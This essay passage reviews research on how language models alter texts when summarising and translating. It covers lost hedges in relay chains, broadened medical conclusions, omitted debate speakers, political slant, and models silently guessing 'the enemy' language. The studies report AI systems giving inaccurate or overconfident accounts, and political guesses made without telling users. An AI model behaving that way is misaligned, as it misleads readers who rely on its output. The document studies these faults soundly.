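In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied how machines relay messages. They gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the same model then received only the new version and the same instruction. They ran each chain for 100 steps and repeated it 100 times.

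Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details in one text, an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. By the end, the text was down to about 50 words and an average of 8.8 details remained. Most of the loss came in the first twenty steps.

| Detail | Example | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Riverside | Survived in every chain |
| Organisation | City Council | Survived in 50% |
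| Dates | September 2026 | 35% survived |
| Vote | 6–3 | Survived in 30% |
| Percentages, quotations and durations | "a turning point" | Under 25% survived, and half were gone within one to three steps |
| Claims and hedges | The budget was "likely to increase" | Under 25% survived, and half were gone after one step |

The model was asked for the important parts, so it was right to shorten the article. A person might also have dropped the number of new jobs. The words expressing doubt disappeared quickly, which is more worrying. However, the article contained only two hedges and two quotations, and a hundred runs on it do not show what would happen to other articles.

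A second test used ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners. The most cautious called the benefits speculative, and the boldest called them a "mathematical fact". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps they were all close to 4.4, with only 0.6 between the highest and the lowest. A frightened dragoman softened everything, but this chain also made cautious claims firmer, so it would hide a scientist's doubts as well as a salesman's exaggeration.

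Ghafouri and Ferrara then showed either the originals or the final versions to groups of about 200 people. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for the final version. Readers found the final versions of the sweetener paragraphs more credible and trustworthy than the originals, whether the original was cautious or bold.

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the process makes texts more authoritative and less informative, but they measured recall on one text and credibility on another. People who read the shortened library article did notice that it gave less information, rating it 2.86 out of 7 on that measure, compared with 3.49 for the original. Some of the sweetener paragraphs were also absurdly timid or boastful, so readers may have been sensible to prefer a moderate version.

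Few people read anything that has passed through a hundred models. Pasting a report into a chatbot involves one step, and a product that finds, summarises and translates an article may involve three or four. The loss of hedges still matters over so few steps, because half of the hedges disappeared in the first one. A result from another test, which used social media posts about changing jobs, also matters here. A separate model judged the emotions in the posts. After 100 steps, 96% of the anxious posts were still recognisably anxious. Ghafouri and Ferrara then told the model to share the post with a human reader, and this single step reduced the figure to 27%. More than half had become hopeful. Someone who asks for a summary of a worried colleague's email is in much the same position as that human reader.

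### Who disappears from a debate

People who rely on a summary of a debate never learn about the speakers it omits. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested five models on 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Three were commercial (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and two were smaller models that anyone can download (Phi-4 and Gemma 3). For each of 1,242 speeches, a different model tried to reconstruct the speaker's main points from the summary alone, and the researchers scored how well the reconstruction matched the speech.

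The order of speaking made the most difference. The Claude models represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the last speakers and omitted many in the middle. GPT-5 had much less of this bias. Cunningham and his colleagues added an instruction to give all speakers equal attention, but it did not correct the bias in any model.

Hierarchical summarisation worked better. The model first summarised each speech separately, under headings such as position, argument and proposal. It then combined the material under each heading and used the results to write a summary of the debate. This reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models, although the GPT-5 and Claude summaries became somewhat less accurate about the earliest speakers. The method took more steps than an ordinary summary, so a longer chain is not always worse. Unlike the library chain, it gave every speech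 its own step, with a list of things to keep.

Speakers of languages with less text online were also represented less well, and hierarchical summarisation did not solve this. The problem also occurred when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. The Parliament often translated through a third language, so some meaning may have been lost before the text reached a model. The scoring may also contribute, because software that compares meanings across languages is less reliable for these same languages.

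The Claude summaries covered left-of-centre parties more fully. In Phi-4's summaries, this bias became measurable only after the hierarchical method reduced the number of speakers left out. The summaries disadvantaged the other parties mainly by omission, and less by misstating what they had said, and someone who read only the summary would have found nothing to object to.

### Broader claims about science and the news

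Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: claims about some people becoming claims about people in general, past tense becoming present tense, and findings becoming recommendations. One original reported that an operation on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional options left. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients.

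The table shows how many more summaries than originals had a broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts. The second request included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

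Asking for accuracy made most of the models more likely to draw broad conclusions. Nobody knows why, though Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether mentioning inaccuracy has an effect like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. They suggest that the models' general tendency to draw broad conclusions may come from post-training, in which people rate a model's answers and may reward confident ones. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

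Three of the models also summarised 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the original articles. The comparison is demanding, since a university press office might exaggerate more than specialists writing for other specialists. The standard was also strict. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counted as a broader claim, though many readers would take the two to mean the same thing.

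These tests ended in March 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated them with models released in 2026. The closest study is *Generics in science communication* (2026), which asked people and models to judge scientific statements. ChatGPT-5's answers favoured unqualified generalisations for reporting science, whereas the human respondents disliked them. The study tested the model's judgments rather than its summaries, but it gives no reason to think the problem has gone away.

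The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest test on news. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The sourcing was seriously wrong or missing in 31%, and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

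The assistants had to find the news as well as summarise it, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for science. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, because AI assistants compete with them for readers. Still, the broadcasters knew their own stories well enough to notice an invented quotation, which most users would miss.

### Political and cultural slant in translation

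*Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) tested translations of European Parliament speeches across 420 language pairs. According to *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), which builds on this work, the models translated the traditional parties of both left and right better than the radical left, the far right and the Greens. This may be because parties outside the mainstream use phrases that were rarer in the training data.

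The slant of a translation can also depend on the source language. Gorovaia and her colleagues cite a 2025 study by Levit and others that found a left-wing slant in translations from Hebrew into English and a right-wing slant in translations from English into Hebrew, though not in every model. They also cite Smirnov (2026), who found that the same civil-society document could sound legitimate or illegitimate in translation, depending on whether the source text was in Russian or Ukrainian.

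In their own experiment, from September 2026, they asked eight models to translate a recipe into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour", without naming the language. The models, which included some of the newest in any of these studies, were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, Mistral Large, GLM-5, Qwen 3.7 Plus, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek v4 Flash. A careful interpreter would have asked which language the person meant. GPT-5 and Claude asked most often, but the models frequently chose a language without asking. All eight tended to choose Russian when the request was in Ukrainian and Arabic when it was in Hebrew.

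The experiment shows that models will guess at politics without telling the user. It is weaker evidence about ordinary translation, because few people leave out the target language and the experiment did not test whether the recipe itself changed.

Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*, examined the content of translations by downloadable models in 24 language pairs. Their software compared each translation with a human one and flagged words or names on sensitive subjects that appeared in only one of the two. Cultural and sociocultural differences made up more than three-quarters of the flags, far more than gender, race or religion. A flag does not prove bias, since two good translators can choose different words. Still, the results suggest that machine translators also have trouble when a language lacks a concept, as human interpreters did with the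 Trinity in Quechua.

Political lean in summaries also varies with the model. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models by asking for neutral summaries of 1,018 political news reports and comparing these with left-wing and right-wing coverage of the same events. Gemini leaned to the right of the other models and GPT slightly to the left. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, arguments for and against a policy survived equally well overall. *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) found little sign that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o summarised a request differently according to the person's sex or ethnic background, although both models were biased when deciding whether to approve it. The evidence for systematic alteration is therefore strongest for lost hedges, broadened claims and missing speakers, and weaker for a consistent political slant.

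### A model compared with a dragoman

A language model has no relatives at the French embassy, no salary to protect and no reason to fear a beating, so it lacks the self-interest and fear that probably explain many of the alterations in Istanbul. It can still lack skill, or work in a language with no word for the concept. Its developer also acts as a patron, with commercial reasons to make it agreeable and perhaps political reasons to avoid offending a government.

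If the merchant and the farmer from the wool sale used the same translation app, neither could complain that the interpreter belonged to the other side. But they would both depend on one company, and a mistake in the app could mislead them both. Nikousios gave Venetian friends news from the grand vizier's chambers, and a company that translates for two rivals could likewise see both sides' messages.

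AI systems differ from human interpreters most in scale. Felipillo could mistranslate only the conversations he attended, and thousands of human interpreters make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. If one model serves millions of people, a tendency too slight for any of them to notice could shift all their messages in the same direction. Such a tendency is also easier to find in a model than in a dragoman, because a researcher can collect ten thousand of the model's outputs.

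### The interpreters people actually have

Comparing models with *NEJM Journal Watch* measures them against experts, but many people have no expert to help them. At most of the emergency visits Flores studied, the family had an untrained interpreter or none, and Punjabi speakers in California's courts usually lack a properly qualified one.

Even older software could translate written instructions reasonably well. In 2019, Elaine Khoong and colleagues tested Google Translate on 647 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions. It translated 92% accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish translations and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. Patients would be unwise to ignore that risk, but without the software they might have gone home with instructions they could not read.

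Newer models can match experts at some narrow tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 models, under tightly worded instructions, were indistinguishable from experts at extracting and appraising evidence from papers on microbes and cancer. The larger models rarely made up information. The models still needed to improve at criticising a study's methods and identifying contradictions. This is a better result than Peters and Chin-Yee's, but the task was different. A model that fills in a form with a study's sample size has less opportunity to exaggerate than one that writes a paragraph about the study.

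None of these studies compared a current model with an untrained interpreter in the same consultation, so the case for the model is indirect. It is strongest for written text in a common language, when the alternative is a child, a stranger or nobody. Speakers of less common languages have the fewest human interpreters, but the case is weaker for them because models also do worse in those languages. Sayeedi and colleagues found that larger models narrowed the gap between related and unrelated languages by about half on one quality score, though a few language pairs still scored near zero.

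### Which of the old checks still work

Comparing a translation with its source is now much easier. Barton could withhold the sultan's letter from London, but someone who uses a language model usually still has the original. A second reader can look at it years later, and a clinic can have a bilingual employee check one summary in twenty. A user who knows only one of the languages still needs help, and a summary is useful mainly to people who don't want to read the whole text. These readers would be sensible to check the sentence on which a decision depends, especially for a missing "may" or "some".

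These checks do not deter a model, because it has no job to lose. A spot check can still find an alteration, but the threat of one matters only if it worries the company behind the model.

Running the same model again is easy and can expose a random error, but it is a poor way to find a systematic one, because the second version will probably have the same fault. When Peters and Chin-Yee retested several models with the same texts, they got about the same rate of broad conclusions as before.

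A different model is a better second interpreter if its errors are not too closely correlated with the first one's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.3 differed enormously in how often they broadened medical findings, so one could have caught many of the other's mistakes. But all the models in *The Hidden Bias* (2025) leaned left on a political questionnaire, perhaps because they had learned from similar text. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found a similar pattern across three parliaments. Two models may therefore agree on a politically sensitive passage only because they learned from the same sources. A model from another country isn't necessarily more independent either. When GPT-5 did choose a language for "the enemy", its choices were closer to those of the Chinese models than to those of the other American ones.

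Back-translation once required a second translator, but an AI system can now do it in seconds. It is best done in a new session, preferably with a different model, so that the system translating back has not seen the original. The method has the same strengths and weaknesses as before, except that a fluent model may hide a bad translation even better than a skilled person would. It is little help in checking a summary, because translating the summary back will not restore the speakers it left out.

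Examiners could test models more thoroughly than people. The American federal court examination covers less than an hour of speech, while an examiner could give a model thousands of passages in every language it offers. But unlike an interpreter, a certified model can change overnight. The company may replace it with a new version that is worse, as several of the newer models were in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests. Changing the temperature or the deployer's instructions can also affect its performance. A certificate would therefore have to name the version, the settings and the language, and expire when any of them changed. The examiner would also need unpublished passages, because published ones may be in the model's training data. *Not too long do read* found that models sometimes reproduced memorised text instead of writing a new summary.

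Liability has to fall on the developer, the deployer or the professional who relied on the output. This differs little from human interpreting, where patients usually sue the hospital. The threat of a lawsuit may affect a large company more than a freelance interpreter, because the company has money to pay damages and a reputation to lose. The company can also blame the clinic's instructions, and the clinic can blame the model. A court could decide who was at fault only if somebody had kept the original, the output, the instructions and a record of the model's version. Without these, an injured patient would be no better able to prove an error than a defendant whose transcript contains only the interpreter's English.

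Witkoff relied on the Kremlin's interpreters, and a negotiator who used the other side's translation software would be taking a similar risk. The negotiator could bring his own software instead, and both sides could compare versions before signing anything. A government can also run a downloadable model on its own computers, which keeps its messages from the developer and prevents outsiders from changing the model's instructions. However, the model would still have the tendencies it acquired in training, and the government would have to find them before it could remove them.
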